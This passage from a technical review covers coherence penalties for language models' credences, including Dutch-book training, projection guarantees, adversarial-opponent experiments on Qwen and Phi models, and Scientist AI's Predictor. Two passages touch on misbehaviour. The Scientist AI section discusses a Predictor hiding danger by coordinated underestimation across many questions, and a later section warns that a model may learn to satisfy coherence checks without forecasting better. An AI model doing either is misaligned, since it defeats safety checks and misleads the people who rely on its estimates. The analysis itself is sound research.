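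The theorem also requires the correction to match the scoring rule. ArbitrageForecaster's correction matches the logarithmic score, but the table reports the Brier score. For example, the correction changes credences of 0.01 in a claim and 0.4 in its negation to 0.11 and 0.89. This improves the logarithmic score whether the claim is true or false, but if the claim is true, the total squared error rises from 1.14 to 1.59.

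### Penalties for incoherence

Corrections of this kind require extra computation for every answer, so it would be better for the model to give coherent credences in the first place. Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit as a penalty during training. A program generates events with known logical relations, prompts the model for their probabilities, and calculates the best Dutch book.

De Finetti's theorem is a representation theorem, meaning one that states exactly when some well-defined objective or belief can explain a set of choices. If the penalty is zero, some probability distribution fits all the credences, so no other coherence test of the same answers could find a fault. Andrews derives similar penalties for choices. Suppose a model buying groceries spends $10 on two apples and four bananas when apples cost $1 and bananas $2, although four apples and two bananas would have cost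 $8. When the prices are swapped, it spends $10 on four apples and two bananas, although the first basket would now cost $8. No stable preferences that favor more fruit over less can explain both purchases. The penalty is the fraction of the budget that the rejected basket would have saved, which here is 0.2. A third penalty applies when no single set of beliefs and preferences can explain a series of investments.

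Andrews suggests asking each question in several wordings, so that the penalty also covers disagreements between paraphrases. A second model could look for questions that expose new faults, Andrews adds. Andrews and Sarkar note that the linear program gives an exact score for a whole group of answers, which may make training less noisy than a learned reward. Neither paper trains a model this way. Andrews warns that beliefs can satisfy every axiom and still be terrible, so the penalty can only supplement other training signals.

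### Guarantees for self-improvement

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, prove that projection can improve a whole model without any labelled answers. They call a model coherent if it gives equivalent inputs, such as a question and its paraphrase, the same distribution over outputs. Their method replaces a model with the nearest coherent one. If the ideal model is itself coherent, then

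d(ideal, new) ≤ d(ideal, old) − d(new, old),

where d is squared distance or one of a family of similar measures, averaged over the inputs. The more the projection changes the model, the larger the guaranteed improvement.

This guarantee depends on whether the inputs are equivalent. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to one wording and 0.3 to another, and the projection gives both 0.5. If the wordings differ slightly in meaning, so that the right answers are 0.55 and 0.45, the error in each answer falls from 0.15 to 0.05. If the right answers are 0.65 and 0.35, the error rises from 0.05 to 0.15. Mohri and colleagues prove that, for squared distance, the projection improves the model if the ideal model's squared distance from coherence is less than a quarter of the squared distance the projection moves the original model.

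The proof also requires the set of permitted models to be convex, meaning it must contain every average of its members. The set of coherent credences in a claim and its negation is convex, but the set of credences that obey the conditional rule isn't. Credences of 1 in A, 0 in B given A, and 0 in "A and B" obey the rule, and so do credences of 0, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which breaks the rule because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0. Neural networks of a fixed size don't generally form a convex set either, so training can at best approximate the projection. The guarantee weakens further when developers calculate the projection from a sample of inputs. Mohri and colleagues also show that only very restrictive conditions allow a guaranteed improvement by every measure in the family at once. They prove theorems but don't train a model.

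Another theory of self-improvement uses "coherence" to mean something closer to mutual support. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines it as how well a model's answers to many questions predict one another. The algorithm repeatedly picks a question and draws a new answer to it, given the current answers to all the others. The paper proves that among methods that favour easily compressed sets of answers, starting from the best available model of the data gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. In practice, that starting point is a pretrained language model, so the supervision comes from what the model has already learned. If the training text contains a popular theory whose false claims fit together well, the algorithm may make the model more confident in that theory.

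### Authors who disagree

Dragonevskiy argues that learning to predict text can itself produce incoherence, as in the earlier example of two authors who disagree about a claim. Suppose each author writes half the corpus, using their own typical style with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and the other's with probability (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is greater than 0. By Bayes' rule, a passage in the first style comes from the first author with probability

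(½ × (1 + ρ)/2) / (½ × (1 + ρ)/2 + ½ × (1 − ρ)/2) = (1 + ρ)/2.

A model that has learned this corpus perfectly therefore gives the claim a probability of (1 + ρ)/2 in the first style and (1 − ρ)/2 in the second. With ρ = 0.4, these are 0.7 and 0.3, as before. An opponent can sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for $0.70 in the first style, buy the same ticket from it for $0.30 in the second, and keep $0.40 whether or not the claim is true.

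A tester who uses only one style won't find this fault, because an average of two coherent authors is coherent. Training won't correct it either, because the loss compares each prediction with one passage and never compares the model's answers in different styles. Training actually penalizes the correction, since a model that answered 0.5 in both styles would have an average logarithmic loss of 0.693 on this claim, compared with 0.611 for the incoherent model.

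Dragonevskiy requires the two credences to match only when the developer has declared the wordings equivalent. If they still differ, Dragonevskiy attributes the fault to a mismatch between what training rewards, which is imitating the corpus, and what users want, rather than to faulty reasoning. The argument applies to models that have only learned to predict text. Later training could reward a chat model for giving the same answer in every style.

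Dragonevskiy looked for this effect in small chat models by asking the same questions in a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format. The average guaranteed profit was 0.15 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.02 for one with 3 billion, and 0.06 for one with 7 billion. The larger models did better than the smallest, but the improvement wasn't steady. This fits the argument but doesn't test it well, since the language and the answer format changed together. The analysis was also unplanned, and the planned measure, incoherence within a single format, was close to zero.

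### Training against an opponent

Dragonevskiy then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model against an opponent that bet on its credences. The opponent could combine two bets, either on a claim and its negation or on the same claim in two formats, and Dragonevskiy added its guaranteed profit to the model's training loss. Control runs used the same questions but trained only on factual answers. A second experiment added a calibration term, the squared error on claims with known truth values.

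| | Before training | Control | Opponent | Opponent and calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | – | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Negation, median profit | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Two formats, average profit | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

The opponent alone nearly eliminated negation errors, but two of the four runs collapsed. The collapsed runs did no better than chance on chains such as "Ana is taller than Ben, and Ben is taller than Cara". Dragonevskiy found two kinds of collapse. In the first, the model gave every claim a credence of about 0.5. In the second, it gave extreme credences that agreed with each other but not with the facts. The opponent can't profit from either, because the credences in a claim and its negation still sum to 1, even when the model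 gives 1 to the false claim and 0 to the true one.

With the calibration term, eight of ten runs met the standard for stability, one narrowly missed it, and one clearly got worse, so collapse became less common but didn't disappear. The term may not account for all of the improvement, because in the second experiment Dragonevskiy also kept the best saved version of each run, using a score that included factual accuracy. This would have screened out some collapsed versions.

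Another set of runs used the calibration term without the opponent. This reduced the median negation profit from 0.282 to 0.118, more than half of the total fall, and adding the opponent removed nearly all of the remaining profit. The calibration term alone didn't reduce the disagreement between formats, so the opponent was responsible for all of that improvement.

The training also helped with one relation that the opponent never bet on. In the second experiment, the average profit on groups of three claims about transitive comparisons fell from 0.0036 before training to 0.0015 after it. In the first experiment, however, errors on conjunctions stayed about the same. Training on pairs of claims therefore doesn't help with every larger group.

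This method still requires knowing which claims are linked, which is harder to determine in ordinary text than in generated questions. Dragonevskiy therefore replaced the exact opponent with a small network that had to find profitable bets among decoys. The network learned to put 75% of its stakes on genuine links, up from about 50%. The model trained against it became about as coherent as the one trained against the exact opponent, but its accuracy on chains of comparisons was lower, at 74%.

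At 7 billion parameters, the opponent again eliminated the median negation profit, but one of four runs collapsed on factual questions and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Halving the weight of the opponent's profit prevented this in two further runs, and increasing the weight of the calibration term prevented it in another two. These four further runs are too few to show that the problem is solved, but they suggest that the right weights depend on the model.

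### Designing for one distribution

The Predictor in Scientist AI is designed to avoid such disagreements. Bengio and colleagues want it to approximate a single Bayesian posterior over statements in natural language. If it matched that posterior exactly, all its answers would come from one distribution and would be coherent. The dataset would record that the two disagreeing authors each made a claim, and both records could be true. Whether the disputed claim is true would be a separate unknown, so the style of a question would no longer suggest which author's answer to imitate.

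A neural network can only approximate this distribution, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that its direct answers may be incoherent. They therefore add an Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements. The Predictor estimates the probabilities of these statements and averages over them. For a mathematical conjecture, the intermediate statement could be that a certain proof sketch is sound. Suppose the Predictor gives the sketch a 0.6 probability of being sound, and gives the conjecture 0.99 if it is and 0.40 if it isn't. The average is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.40, or about 0.75. If the Predictor's direct answer for the conjecture is 0.60, the two answers are inconsistent, and training can penalise the difference.

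Such a penalty doesn't show which answer to change. When the two methods disagreed strongly in Potash's experiment, the sum over intermediate claims was usually closer to the truth for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the direct answer was usually closer for Claude Haiku 5.5. The Predictor also has to fit its prior and a fixed dataset, which should help resolve such conflicts if the data are informative enough. Its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses a prediction, so that it has no incentive to influence events.

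Bengio and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous Predictors are, training is unlikely to produce one that causes serious harm despite a separate safety check. To hide a danger, a Predictor would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training doesn't directly reward this. The proof needs the assumption of rarity because a Predictor may consistently underestimate a danger without contradicting itself. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computation. The Predictor's accuracy depends on further assumptions about how well training works and whether its statements keep their intended meanings. The paper sets out requirements for a Predictor but doesn't test one, and there is still no finished algorithm for turning texts into records of claims.

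### Ruling out empty and overconfident answers

The collapsed runs show that pressure for coherence can produce empty answers or overconfident ones. Overconfidence is harder to notice because it can look like progress. Dragonevskiy measured how far credences were from 0.5, on a scale where 0.5 scores 0 and certainty scores 1. Even before the new training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question, although many questions were about invented things. Its low incoherence within a single format may therefore partly reflect unjustified certainty.

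Testing on known facts would expose a model that answers 0.5 to everything, but it can miss overconfidence, because a model that is certain and right about every fact in the test gets a perfect score and may still be certain about things it can't know. A better test would mix known facts with invented claims and cases where the probability is known, such as drawing a red ball from an urn where 30 of the 100 balls are red. A well-trained model should be confident about the facts, close to 0.5 on the invented claims, and close to 0.3 on the urn. SmolLM3, another small model, shows part of this pattern, since it is much more confident about real things than invented ones.

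Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better, so tests also need relations and wordings absent from training. Dragonevskiy trained a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, and tested it with a Russian phrase for "it is false that" which it hadn't seen in training. The median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the control. With the phrase used in training, the median profit was almost zero, so most of the improvement carried over to the new wording.

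Medians can hide serious failures, however. For Phi-3.5-mini, the median negation profit was zero to four decimal places, but the average was 0.076, down from 0.221 in the control. An average of 0.076 means that the sum of the credences in a claim and its negation differed from 1 by about 0.15 on average. Since at least half the pairs summed to almost exactly 1, some of the others must have been far off. A developer should therefore report the worst pairs as well as the median, and check whether the model is right about them. Dragonevskiy's questions were also all generated from templates, so it is unknown whether the improvement would carry over to ordinary text.
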